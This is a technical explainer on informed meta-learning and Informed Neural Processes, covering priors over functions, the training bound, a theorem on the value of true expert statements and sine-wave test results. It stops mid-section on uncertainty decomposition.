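# Conditioning black-box meta-learners on human-readable expert knowledge: what it offers for transparency and oversight, and where it fails

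## Meta-learners, priors over functions and what an expert could add

Informed meta-learning is a machine-learning method that gives a model a person's knowledge about a new problem along with any data from that problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2024) named the method in *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations*. It builds on meta-learning, which trains a model on many small problems so that it can learn a new one from few examples. An ordinary meta-learner acquires expectations about new problems from its training problems, and nobody writes those expectations down. Informed meta-learning lets an expert shift them with a few numbers or a sentence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar claim that this makes the model's biases "steerable", and the experiments behind the method measure how well the model predicts. Any conclusion about whether the method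 also helps people understand and supervise the model has to be inferred from these results, which were gathered for another purpose.

### Ten readings and many curves

A weather station has recorded the air temperature ten times between midnight and nine in the morning, and someone wants to predict the rest of the day. A function here is a rule that assigns one temperature to every time of day. Its graph is a curve, and infinitely many curves pass close to all ten readings. One climbs until mid-afternoon and then falls, another climbs until midnight, and a third swings by thirty degrees between each reading and the next but still passes through them all. Because these curves fit the readings equally well, a learner that makes any prediction for the afternoon must favour some of them on other grounds. This preference is the learner's inductive bias. The term is neutral, since a learner needs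 some bias to predict anything beyond the ten readings.

Probability theory gives the preference an exact form. A prior over functions assigns probabilities to possible functions before the learner has seen any data from the problem at hand. It is often easiest to think of a prior as a recipe for drawing functions at random. In one of their tests, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw curves of the form f(x) = ax + sin(bx) + c, with a between −1 and 1, b between 0 and 6, and c between −1 and 1. Under that recipe a wave on a gentle slope is likely and a parabola is impossible. When data D arrive, Bayes' theorem multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability of the data under that function, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

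p(f | D) ∝ p(D | f) p(f)

The result is the posterior over functions. To predict the output y at a new input x, the learner averages the predictions of all functions, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, f) p(f | D) df

A toy case shows how much a forecast can depend on the prior. The learner has only two candidate curves, one that peaks at three in the afternoon (prior probability 0.9) and one that climbs until midnight (0.1). If the ten morning readings fit both equally well, the posterior is still 0.9 and 0.1, and the weight each curve gets in the afternoon forecast comes entirely from the prior. A reading at five o'clock that is thirty times as probable under the second curve changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the first curve to 30 to 9 in favour of the second, whose probability rises to about 0.77. The prior therefore matters most when data are few, or when they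 come from hours at which the candidate curves fit about equally well.

The usual score for such predictions is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the value that occurred. A learner that gave the true outcome a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.61. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the score uses a probability density instead, so it can rise above zero. The score penalizes confident errors heavily, and a learner does best on average by reporting exactly the uncertainty it has.

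### Learning a prior from other tasks

Experts have usually supplied inductive bias by hand. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, noted that the expert's knowledge may be inaccurate and that only part of it may reach the learner. Baxter proposed learning the bias from an "environment" of related tasks instead. In handwriting recognition, for example, one task is to tell the letter A from all other characters, and another is to tell B from all others. A preprocessing step that straightens rotated characters helps with every such task, and a learner that works on many of them could discover such a step for itself.

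Baxter proved that a bias which works well on sufficiently many training tasks will probably work well on new tasks from the same environment. When a neural network learns the features, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to a + b/n, where n is the number of training tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the available feature sets. The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of training tasks increases. In Baxter's experiment, a distance measure trained on 400 Japanese characters also worked, unchanged, for learning 2,600 others. The guarantee does not cover tasks from a different environment.

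Current meta-learners follow this scheme. A task consists of a function to be learned and some data from it, which the developers divide into a context set (the labelled examples the learner receives) and a target set (the examples it must predict). For the weather station, each past day can be a task, with the morning readings as context and the rest of the day as target. During training, the model reads one day's context set, predicts the target set and receives a log-likelihood score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to raise that score over thousands of days. The weights then stay fixed, and on a new day the model predicts as soon as it has read the context set. If the context set is empty, the model outputs its prior.

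*Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, introduced a family of meta-learners called neural processes (NPs). An NP takes a context set of input-output pairs and outputs a distribution over functions in a single forward pass. An encoder network turns each pair into a vector, and the average of these vectors, which does not depend on their order, determines the distribution of a random vector z. A decoder network then takes a sample of z and any new input and returns a prediction. Each sample of z gives a whole curve, so repeated sampling shows the range of curves that remain possible under the model. In the paper's plots of samples after 1, 10 and 100 context points, the curves spread widely away from the single point and close in on the true curve as points are added. The Gaussian process, an older tool for the same job, uses an explicit formula, the kernel,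 for how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. An NP instead learns an implicit kernel from its training data. It runs much faster as data grow, but it lacks some of the Gaussian process's mathematical guarantees and has no kernel formula that a person could read.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks (PFNs). These are transformers, the type of network behind large language models, that train only on synthetic datasets generated by a computer program. The program might draw random weights for a small neural network, draw random inputs and compute the outputs. The transformer is given part of the resulting dataset and must predict the hidden outputs. Müller and colleagues proved that minimising the average negative log-likelihood on such datasets also minimises the average divergence between the network's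 predictions and the exact Bayesian ones. The method can therefore approximate Bayesian inference for any prior that a program can sample from. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which makes predictions on tables of data. The latest version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks first on the TabArena benchmark and accepts a million rows, up from a thousand in the first version. Conventional networks tuned by specialists still beat it on the largest tables.

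### Why the prior is a black box

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe priors learned in this way as "largely black-box", and criticise both their obscure origin and the user's limited control over them. The prior is stored in the network's weights, which every training task has helped to shape, so nobody can point to the place where the expectation of an afternoon peak is stored. If most of the training days came from an Alaskan summer, the model's predictions will be biased towards Alaskan summers, and a user in Lisbon could not tell this from the weights. After training, users can influence an ordinary meta-learner only through the context set. A forecaster who knows that a cold front will arrive at noon can wait for colder readings or make some up, but cannot tell the model about the front.

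The complaint about origin needs some qualification for PFNs, because people wrote the program that generates their tasks. Müller and colleagues count interpretability among the advantages of Bayesian inference because the prior "describes the expectations of the model". But the consequences of a readable program can still be unclear. TabPFN's generator builds random causal graphs with noise at each node and takes the table's columns from random nodes, and it would be hard for anyone to say what that implies for a particular table of patients. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) argue for PFNs in *Position* but concede that these networks "hide the latent from the user". The latent is the graph or set of weights behind a dataset, and the user can learn what the network has inferred about it only from the predictions. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*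 (2026) points out that TabPFN's uncertainty is closely tied to its designed prior, so a user who cannot tell what the prior covers has little basis for trusting the stated uncertainty.

The user of a standard PFN can't change the prior either, but its developers can. For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed the generator to produce more realistic tables with many columns, and tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows, then trained a new model. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it doesn't help a doctor who has one small table and knows a relevant fact about it. Müller and colleagues propose giving PFNs an extra input for what the user knows, and they cite earlier work in which users could give a PFN their beliefs about where a function's optimum lies.

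### Three sources of inductive bias

An engineer can build the bias in by hand, an approach known as *informed machine learning*. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) lists four places where the knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of functions under consideration, the learning algorithm and the final choice of function. Kaden, Saralajew and Villmann (2024) give examples in *Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning Systems*. In physics, a system's differential equations can restrict which solutions the learner may accept. In a study of tumour patients' survival times with sparse data, researchers used tumour grades to constrain the model. In cancer research, a network's connections can mirror known biological relations. A colleague can read such a bias in the code or the equations, and some of these constraints are certain to hold. But even a requirement as simple as "this curve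 never falls" can take considerable engineering, according to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, and each new piece of knowledge requires more.

A meta-learner learns its prior from a collection of training tasks, so nobody specifies it by hand. The bias comes from whatever the tasks have in common, which may include regularities that no expert has noticed or that no expert would endorse.

The remaining source is a statement that an expert writes and the model reads. The expert does not need an engineer for each new task, but someone must first assemble a training collection that pairs every task with its own statement. Such collections are scarce in the fields where expert knowledge would help most. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest working around this in medicine by training a model on common diseases, which have plentiful records and textbook descriptions, and then giving it a specialist's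 account of a rare disease together with a handful of cases.

Conditioning a meta-learner on a description of the task predates this proposal. Denevi, Pontil and Ciliberto (2020), in *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine-Tuning*, worked it out for linear learners. Their learner chooses a vector of weights w by minimising its average error on the data plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − θ‖², which pulls w towards a bias vector θ. Standard meta-learning finds one θ for all tasks, and the best choice is the average of the tasks' ideal weight vectors. If the tasks fall into two distant clusters, that average lies between them and suits neither.

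Denevi and colleagues therefore learn a function τ that maps side information s about a task to a bias vector τ(s) for that task. In their analysis, the advantage over a single θ is the average squared distance between the best τ(s) and the overall average. When the ideal vectors scatter around points on a circle of radius r, and s identifies the point, the advantage is exactly r². When s is unrelated to what distinguishes the tasks, the best τ is constant and the advantage is zero. A description therefore helps only to the extent that it captures differences between tasks. The same team's sequel, *Conditional Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2021), uses side information to select a whole representation of the data.

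None of this requires a person to understand the side information. In Denevi and colleagues' cluster example, it is just a sample of inputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar keep the conditioning but use a knowledge statement K, which is included in each training task. The model learns a mapping from K to an informed prior, p(f|K), which should give almost no probability to functions that contradict the statement. They also drop the restriction to linear learners, and their implementation is a neural process with a second input for K. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) presents a related method that requires less of the expert, who makes pairwise comparisons of the new task with earlier ones instead of describing it.

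### What counts as knowledge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set three conditions that separate knowledge from additional data.

1. A human can interpret it. It may take a quite different form from the data, such as a sentence about a table of numbers.
2. It is true, though it may be incomplete. "This function is linear" leaves the slope open, and many wordings can express the same fact.
3. The expert already understands how it bears on the task, that is, how the statement relates to the process that generates the data.

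Kobalczyk and van der Schaar contrast their work with earlier work by Iwata and Kumagai, who gave a meta-learner the names of the columns in each dataset. Column names are legible, but the name "blood pressure" does not describe how blood pressure relates to the diagnosis, whereas the statement that high blood pressure often accompanies heart disease does. A model may learn during training which relationships tend to go with certain names, and its predictions may improve as a result. Column names still fail the third condition, because the expert would not know what the model had learned and so could not predict the effect of changing a name. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that the link between names and values is likely to shift from one setting to another, which puts the second condition in doubt as well.

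The second condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because it is an assumption about experts, who are sometimes wrong. Informed meta-learning addresses one of the two limits Baxter saw in hand-supplied bias, the amount of knowledge that reaches the learner, but it does not make that knowledge more accurate. The third condition requires the expert to understand how the statement relates to the world, but not how the model will use it.

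### Statement, mapping and prediction

A person who wants to see what an informed meta-learner is doing might therefore ask to see any of three things. The *statement* is what the expert gave the model. The *mapping* is the learned function that turns the statement into an informed prior. The *prediction* is what the model outputs, with or without data from the task. Transparency is how well a person can see and understand each of these. Oversight is the ability to use what one sees to catch and correct a wrong prediction before anyone acts on it. A model can offer much of one and little of the other. For example, an expert may read the whole statement without knowing that half of it had no effect on the prediction.

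By design, the expert can read the statement, and can also see the prediction, at least where it can be plotted. The mapping is a neural network, as opaque as the prior it replaces, so the expert has to judge it by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Suppose that the forecaster writes "cold front at noon, high of 4 °C" and the sampled curves peak at 9 °C. The forecaster can narrow down the cause by removing the ten readings and sampling again from the informed prior alone. If the curves still peak at 9 °C, the mapping has failed to represent the statement correctly. If they now stay below 4 °C, either the model weighed the statement against the readings badly, or the morning had already proved the forecast wrong. Agreement between the statement and the curves is harder to interpret. If the curves stay below 4 °C, the model may have used the figure, or it may have relied on the words "cold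 front", which happened to accompany cold days in its training data. The result from this one day can't distinguish between the two explanations.

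## How a written statement is turned into a prior

*Informed Meta-Learning* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2024), an early version of the paper that named the method, builds the mapping from knowledge K to a prior p(f|K) into a network called the Informed Neural Process (INP). Its test on sine waves is the easiest to follow because readers can calculate what the informed prior should be and compare it with the curves the network produces.

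### The assumed source of data and statements

Every task begins with a function f, a random draw from the prior p(f). Noisy measurements of f make up the context set D_C and the target set. Separately, an expert who knows something about f writes K. The joint probability is

p(f, D_C, K) = p(f) p(D_C | f) p(K | f)

This product assumes that the data and the statement are independent given f. That is, the expert writes from knowledge of the function, without looking at the noisy readings that the model will receive. If a forecaster noticed a chance upward drift in the morning's readings and wrote "rising trend", the assumption would fail and the model would count the same noise twice.

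The factor p(K|f) describes how experts talk about functions. It is a probability rather than a fixed rule because statements vary in wording and completeness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that this factor stays stable, so a given statement must mean the same thing at every hospital even if the functions and measurements differ.

Under these assumptions, Bayes' theorem gives the prior that an ideal learner would hold after reading K, and the posterior it would hold after seeing data as well:

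p(f | K) ∝ p(K | f) p(f)

p(f | D_C, K) ∝ p(D_C | f) p(K | f) p(f)

Conditioning on an expert's written statement K works the same way as conditioning on a measurement. It multiplies each function's probability by the probability that an expert would write K about that function.

In the sine test, the functions are f(x) = ax + sin(bx) + c. The statement "b is 2.5" has probability zero for every function with a different b, and it gives no information about a and c, which the experimenters draw separately. The ideal informed prior therefore fixes b at 2.5 and leaves a and c spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every curve drawn from this prior contains the same sine wave, with about 1.6 cycles between x = −2 and x = 2, added to a line whose slope and height vary.

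An INP learns from examples to approximate the result of this multiplication rather than computing it, because nobody could write down p(K|f) for sentences about the weather.

### From "b is 2.5" to a set of curves

Suppose the true function is 0.4x + sin(2.5x) − 0.3 and the expert states the value of b. The INP then goes through five steps.

1. The data encoder, a network with three layers, turns each context pair (x, y) into a vector of 128 numbers. It pools these vectors into a single vector, r_C.
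2. The knowledge encoder turns K into another vector of 128 numbers, k. In this test K is not prose. Each fact consists of three digits that identify the parameter (0, 1, 0 for b) followed by its value, here 2.5. If K contains two facts, their order makes no difference.
3. The INP adds r_C and k, number by number. A further network turns the sum into a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of a latent variable z, and these define a Gaussian distribution, q(z | r_C, k).
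4. The model draws one z at random from this Gaussian.
5. The decoder takes z and any input x, and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the output y. With z held constant, moving x from −2 to 2 traces out one curve.

Garnelo and colleagues contrast the neural process with the simpler conditional neural process, which has no z and outputs only a mean and a spread for each x separately. This difference affects how easily a person can see what a statement did. If the expert had given the slope a and left b open, the mean at each x would average waves of many frequencies, which largely cancel out far from x = 0, but each curve sampled from the neural process would still show a definite wave.

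When there are no data, the model sets r_C to a vector of zeros. The Gaussian then depends on k alone, and the sampled curves are draws from the model's version of the informed prior. Adding data narrows the range of curves further. Since f(0) = c, a reading at x = 0 determines the height of the curves, up to noise, but does not determine their slopes.

Some sets of readings fit more than one curve, and only the statement can decide between them. For example, the true function passes through noise-free readings at x = −1, 0 and 1, but 0.4x + sin(0.64x) − 0.3 also comes within 0.002 of all three. At x = 2, the true function is −0.46 and the other curve is 1.46. The statement "b is 2.5" rules out the second curve, in which b is 0.64.

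For statements in English, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the knowledge encoder with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and use its vector for the whole text as k. They adjust only the weights in RoBERTa's normalisation layers, which are a small fraction of the total. Their weather test has 507 training days, each with a two-sentence forecast, so the mapping from English to temperature curves must come from those examples and whatever RoBERTa already encodes about language.

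To make a prediction, the INP averages over all values of z:

p(y | x, D_C, K) = ∫ p(y | x, z) q(z | r_C, k) dz

Here p(y | x, z) is the decoder's Gaussian distribution for the output at x, given one z, and q(z | r_C, k) is the weight the encoder gives that z. This is the Bayesian averaging formula with z in place of f and a learned Gaussian in place of the exact posterior. The integral cannot be computed exactly, so in testing Kobalczyk and van der Schaar approximate it with 32 draws of z. Neural processes in general use this form, and *From Regression to Inference* (2026) applies it, without K, to neural architecture search, the automated design of networks.

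### How training gives the statement its meaning

Training should raise the log-likelihood of the target outputs, but that quantity is the logarithm of an integral over 128 dimensions. A handful of random draws would estimate it badly, because most curves drawn on the basis of two or three readings miss the true one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore follow Garnelo and colleagues and maximise a lower bound on it, known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

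log p(y_T | x_T, r_C, k) ≥ E[log p(y_T | x_T, z)] − KL( q(z | r_T, k) ‖ q(z | r_C, k) )

Here x_T and y_T are the inputs and outputs of the target set, and r_T is the vector that the data encoder produces from both. E is the average over draws of z from q(z | r_T, k).

The correct answers are available during training, so the encoder can use them to propose values of z that produce curves close to the right one. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by the encoder's Gaussian, q(z | r_T, k), allows z to be drawn from that Gaussian. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, then gives the bound.

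The first term on the right rewards reconstruction. The encoder is given the answers, and the decoder must recover them from z. On its own, this term would be useless for prediction, because the network could pass the answers through z and ignore both the context set and the statement.

The second term prevents this. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the average, under p, of log(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. Here it compares the distribution over z that the encoder infers when given the answers with the one it infers from the context set and the statement K alone. The term therefore penalizes any information in z that the context set and K do not predict.

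A numerical example shows how this penalty trains the mapping. Suppose one coordinate of z encodes the frequency of the wave (a real network need not be so tidy). When the encoder sees the answers, it places this coordinate at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a statement or any data, its best guess is broad, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is 2.31 nats. If the statement leads the encoder to a guess centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.32. If the guess is equally narrow but centred on 0, the penalty is 12.8. Over many tasks, the encoder does best by narrowing the coordinates that the statement settles and leaving the others wide. Tasks with b near 2.5 have widely varying slopes, so a narrow guess about the slope would often be wrong and incur a large penalty.

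The bound does not include a check that the sampled curves have b = 2.5. The vector for "b is 2.5" gets its meaning only by making the answers less surprising, and anything else that reliably accompanied the statement in training would lower the penalty too.

The two papers also derive the bound differently. Garnelo and colleagues start from a fixed prior over z, but the distribution of z given the context set is intractable, so they substitute the encoder's output for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the INP's predictions through the encoder's output, so the bound holds for their model without approximation. But the same encoder produces both the informed prior and the informed posterior, and only training, not the architecture, pushes the posterior towards the Bayesian update of the prior.

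### Why the statement is sometimes blanked

During training, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace k with zeros at random, in 30% of cases in the sine and weather tests and 50% in a test on bird images, because a statement may be missing when someone uses the model. If every training task came with a statement, the network would first receive a zero vector in use, and its output could be anything. With blanking, the network learns to treat zeros as the absence of a statement. The number of context points also varies at random, between 0 and 10, so the same weights can make predictions with or without a statement and with or without context points.

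| Context set | Statement | What the sampled curves represent |
|---|---|---|
| empty | blank | the prior, p(f) |
| empty | given | the informed prior, p(f \| K) |
| given | blank | the posterior from data alone, p(f \| D_C) |
| given | given | the posterior from both, p(f \| D_C, K) |

A user can hold the weights and the data constant and run the model with and without the statement. If the random draws are also matched, or numerous enough to average out, any change in the curves comes from the statement. Comparing two separately trained networks would be less clean, because they would also differ for other reasons, such as their random starting weights. Blanking the statement makes this kind of inspection possible, though Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't present it for that purpose.

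Because the blanking is random, a blank contains no information about f. In real use, an expert's silence may be informative. For example, if a forecaster writes only when something unusual is coming, a blank implies that the day will be ordinary. An INP trained with random blanking cannot learn this, so it falls back on its average over all days.

Ashman, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context In-Context Learning with Transformer Neural Processes*, trained a related network that can optionally take extra datasets from the same source as the context set, instead of a statement. In their synthetic test, the number of extra datasets varied from zero to five during training. With none, the network performed almost as well as an equivalent network without the optional input (average log-likelihood of −0.607 versus −0.598). One extra dataset raised the log-likelihood to −0.499, and five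 raised it to −0.466.

### Other ways to merge statement and data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried three ways of combining r_C and k, and addition, the simplest, worked best in most cases. Concatenating the two vectors instead gives the next network separate weights for the data and the statement, but the encoders that produce the vectors can already learn most of what those extra weights could provide.

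Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) instead lets the statement change how the model processes the data. A network processes the data, and k determines how much to scale and shift the features inside it, which can shrink a feature to nothing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used FiLM for the weather test. They also added an attention mechanism, which weights the context points differently for each time of day to be predicted, because plain neural processes tend to fit their context points loosely and understate the variance.

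The idea applies beyond neural processes. In general, some part ω of a learning algorithm is a function of the knowledge K, written ω = i(K). Training determines i, which then stays fixed.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) offers another choice of ω. MAML looks for starting weights θ₀ from which a neural network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. In the informed version, the statement sets the starting weights. After one step on the context set, the network's weights are

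θ = i(K) − α ∇L(D_C)

where L is the prediction error on the context set, the gradient ∇L is taken at the starting weights i(K), and α is the step size. Denevi and colleagues' function from side information to a bias vector is the counterpart for linear learners. With an empty context set, this version returns the single function that i(K) encodes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer a distribution, because a statement such as "the function is linear" picks out a whole region of functions. For someone checking the model there is a further advantage. A spread of curves with one wave and many slopes shows that the model has left the slope open, whereas a single curve would have to display some slope or other.

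### Why a true statement helps on average

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar support the method with a theorem, which they adapt from one that Ashman and colleagues proved for extra datasets. It compares two ideal learners, one that sees only the context set and one that also sees K. The yardstick is p(y | x, f), the distribution of the output for someone who knows the true function. Theorem 1 states that

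E[ KL( p(y | x, f) ‖ p(y | x, D_C, K) ) ] ≤ E[ KL( p(y | x, f) ‖ p(y | x, D_C) ) ]

A true statement does not move the prediction further from the truth, on average across functions, context sets and statements drawn from the assumed process.

In the simplest example, the function is a straight line through the origin with a slope of +1 or −1, each equally likely, and the context set is empty. At x = 1 the output is close to +1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. A learner without K must give each case half of its probability. Its density at the output is then half the true density, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A learner given the K "the slope is +1" predicts the correct distribution, and its divergence is 0.

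The proof begins by splitting the divergence into two parts:

KL( p(y | x, f) ‖ p(y | x, D_C, K) ) = −H[p(y | x, f)] − E[log p(y | x, D_C, K)]

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is, and E here is the average over outputs from the true function. H[p(y | x, f)] reflects only the noise that remains when the function is known. This term is the same whether or not the learner sees K, so it cancels in the comparison.

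The remaining part is the learner's average surprise at the true output. Consider all the tasks that share the same context set and the same statement. Their functions differ, but an ideal learner weights these functions correctly, so the outputs across all these tasks follow the learner's own predictive distribution. This step uses the assumption that data and statement are independent given f. The learner's average surprise therefore equals the entropy of its own prediction, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of entropies:

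E[ H[p(y | x, D_C, K)] ] ≤ E[ H[p(y | x, D_C)] ]

This is the standard information-theoretic result that conditioning does not increase entropy on average. The prediction without K is a mixture of the learner's predictions under each possible statement, and a mixture is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. The gap between the two sides is the mutual information between y and K given the data, which is the information about the output that the statement adds to the data. In the two-slope example, it is 0.69 nats.

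This last inequality holds only on average. Ashman and colleagues write it as if it held for every set of extra datasets, which is too strong, although their theorem needs only the average. A true statement can leave an ideal learner less certain than before. In the weather station example, the curve peaks at three in the afternoon on 90% of days and climbs until midnight on the other 10%. A warm front is near on 90% of the climbing days and 10% of the ordinary days. When the forecaster reports a warm front, the probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. On days without a front it falls to 0.07, so the average over all days is 0.18, below the initial 0.33. But on 9% of days, the ordinary ones with a front, a true and relevant report lowers the probability of the correct curve from 0.9 to 0.5. An expert who saw the forecast get worse on such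 a day would have no reason to conclude that the model had misread the report.

### When the gain is more than zero

Theorem 1 allows the gain to be zero, as it would be for a statement that told the learner nothing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the gain is strictly positive if, before any data arrive, K carries some information about the output at the input in question:

I(y; K | x) = H[p(y | x)] − E[ H[p(y | x, K)] ] > 0

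Their proof treats empty and non-empty context sets separately. The strict gain comes from the empty ones, and the others contribute a gain of at least zero. The proof therefore also requires a nonzero chance of an empty context set, which the sine test provides because one task in eleven has no context points. Without that chance, the gain could vanish, since a statement could add nothing if every task came with enough clean data to identify the function. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that three noise-free readings are enough to determine a, b and c in the sine test, but the readings at −1, 0 and 1 described earlier show that the location of the points also matters.

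The condition can hold at some inputs and fail at others. In the two-slope example, both lines pass through zero at x = 0, so knowing the slope does not help there. A statement such as "values below x = 0 stay under 5" may also be uninformative about positive inputs. For statements of this kind, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only that K be informative on average over all inputs, and the strict gain then also holds on average.

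Noise also reduces the gain. If the standard deviation of the noise in the two-slope example rises from 0.2 to 1, the outputs of the two lines overlap heavily at x = 1. Knowing the slope then reduces the loss by about 0.34 nats instead of 0.69, and no statement could reduce it further.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the sine test, f(0) = c, so knowing that b is 2.5 does not help predict the output at x = 0 when there are no data. A reading at x = 1 measures a + sin(b) + c, so knowing b then helps to separate c from the other terms. A statement can thus become useful at an input only after some data are available.

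Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that more informative statements bring predictions closer to the truth. This is nearly true by definition, because they call one source of statements more informative than another when it leaves less entropy on average, and they have already equated lower entropy with smaller divergence in the proof of Theorem 1.

### From the ideal learner to a trained network

Theorem 1 concerns exact posteriors, but an INP only approximates them because it has a limited number of training tasks, a Gaussian over z and an encoder of modest size. Ashman and colleagues saw this gap in a synthetic test, where they trained a smaller, simpler network in addition to their main one. Both networks could read the extra datasets, and the theorem applied equally to both. But the extra datasets did not help the smaller network, which Ashman and colleagues attributed to its limited capacity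 and the difficulty of the task. With too few training tasks, an INP can even predict worse with a true statement than without one.

The theorem also averages over the process the learner assumes, so its guarantee no longer holds if the model is used on data that follow different patterns. McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning not to Learn*, reused the INP and its training bound and found that true knowledge can worsen predictions after such a change.

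Kobalczyk and van der Schaar restrict the theorem to true statements, but the mathematics requires only that the learner has the right p(K|f), which can assign probability to false statements. If an expert names the wrong slope one time in ten and the learner allows for this, the average divergence in the two-slope example is 0.33 nats, below the 0.69 nats without a statement. If the learner instead treats every statement as certain, the divergence is 50 nats when it reads "+1" and the slope is −1. An INP trained only on accurate statements cannot learn from them how often experts are wrong.

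The proof does not require that a person be able to read the knowledge K. In Ashman and colleagues' version, K is a collection of datasets, and the proof would also hold if K were a serial number that identified the function. The theorem therefore supports giving a model more information in any form, but other evidence is needed to justify giving it in an expert's own words.

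## What Informed Neural Processes achieved in tests

By the theorem, a true statement helps an ideal learner on average, but a trained network may not achieve this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the INP on synthetic curves, temperatures in Alaska and photographs of birds. They kept the implementation simple and did not try to beat the best existing systems. They mainly compared the INP with a plain neural process, the uninformed baseline, so the results measure what a statement adds to one kind of model.

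### Which fact about a sine wave helps most

The sine test used 1,000 functions of the form ax + sin(bx) + c for training and 500 new ones for testing. The model received either a statement of the exact value of one or two parameters or no information about them. It then received some noisy readings at random positions between x = −2 and x = 2 and predicted 100 further points. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

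| Parameters stated | 0 readings | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 292.7 | 218.1 | 97.4 | 47.0 | 8.5 |
| c (height) | 222.1 | 192.6 | 88.7 | 45.8 | 7.9 |
| a (slope) | 196.2 | 165.9 | 75.3 | 34.6 | 7.2 |
| a and c | 106.8 | 145.1 | 64.8 | 31.7 | 4.5 |
| b (frequency) | 80.9 | 47.8 | 10.8 | −1.6 | −9.1 |
| b and c | 49.3 | 40.6 | 8.9 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| a and b | 43.1 | 30.3 | 3.1 | −3.4 | −9.3 |

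The scores appear to be totals over the 100 target points. On that scale, a forecaster who knew every function exactly would average about −19, because of the noise.

With no readings, stating b cuts the loss from 292.7 to 80.9, which is lower than the model's loss with three readings and no statement. Stating c helps only about as much as one reading. A few readings are enough to fix the height of a curve but give little information about its frequency, so the expert's statement adds most to the readings when it supplies the frequency. After five readings, adding c to b makes no difference.

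Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that two facts help more than one, which is true on average, but knowing b alone helps more than knowing a and c together at every number of readings. How much a fact helps depends on which differences between tasks it resolves, as in Denevi and colleagues' analysis of linear learners. It also depends on the collection of tasks. If b had ranged from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 6, the wave would have been almost flat and knowing its frequency would have helped little.

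In the table, adding a single reading when the model is given a and c raises its loss from 106.8 to 145.1, although extra data can't hurt an ideal learner on average. This rise is probably too large to be due to chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report standard errors of 96.0 and 149.7, which would make the rise meaningless, but these figures are probably standard deviations across the 500 tasks. The standard errors would then be about 4 and 7. A possible reason for the rise is that several separate frequencies can fit one reading once a and c are known, and a single Gaussian over z represents separate possibilities poorly.

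When the experimenters withheld the statement, the INP did about as well as the plain neural process. Adding the second input therefore did not weaken the model's predictions from data alone, and the gains in the table are not due to an artificially weak baseline. Exact Bayesian regression on the same curves still does better than the INP.

### Frequencies that were rare in training

To test whether a statement can help with tasks unlike those in training, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew b from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 in training and 3 in testing, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Values above 4 occur in about one in six test tasks but only one in 44 training tasks. The statement gave the true value of b.

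One graph shows that, without a statement, the model did markedly worse on the test tasks than on the training tasks, and that knowing b removed much of the difference. A second graph sorts tasks by their value of b, with no readings available. The uninformed model's loss grows as b moves away from the values common in training, while the INP keeps its advantage even at values absent from training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that the INP can generalise to unseen statements.

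The design made this easier than it would usually be. The statement named the quantity that had shifted, but an expert may not know which property of the new tasks has changed. If the slopes had shifted instead, a statement about b would have helped little. It also helps that b is a number, because a network that has learned how 3.8 and 4.1 affect a curve can extend the pattern to 4.6. Words have no such order. In the early version of the paper, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar hope that a model trained on the word "increasing" will correctly interpret "decreasing" without having been trained on it, because the language encoder already relates the two, but none of their experiments tests this.

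They also explain why new statements are hard in general. If experts describe functions the same way as before, a statement with a new meaning must refer to a function unlike those in training. The network then has to both interpret an unfamiliar statement and produce an unfamiliar kind of curve.

### Where along the curve a statement helps

An average score does not show which part of a prediction a statement improved. For this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the model's uncertainty at each input x. They split it into epistemic uncertainty, which concerns which function is right, and the noise that would remain even if the function were known. If G stands for whatever the model has received (a statement, some readings, both or neither), the split is

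H[p(y | x, G)] = I(y; f | x, G) + E[ H[p(y | x, f)] ]

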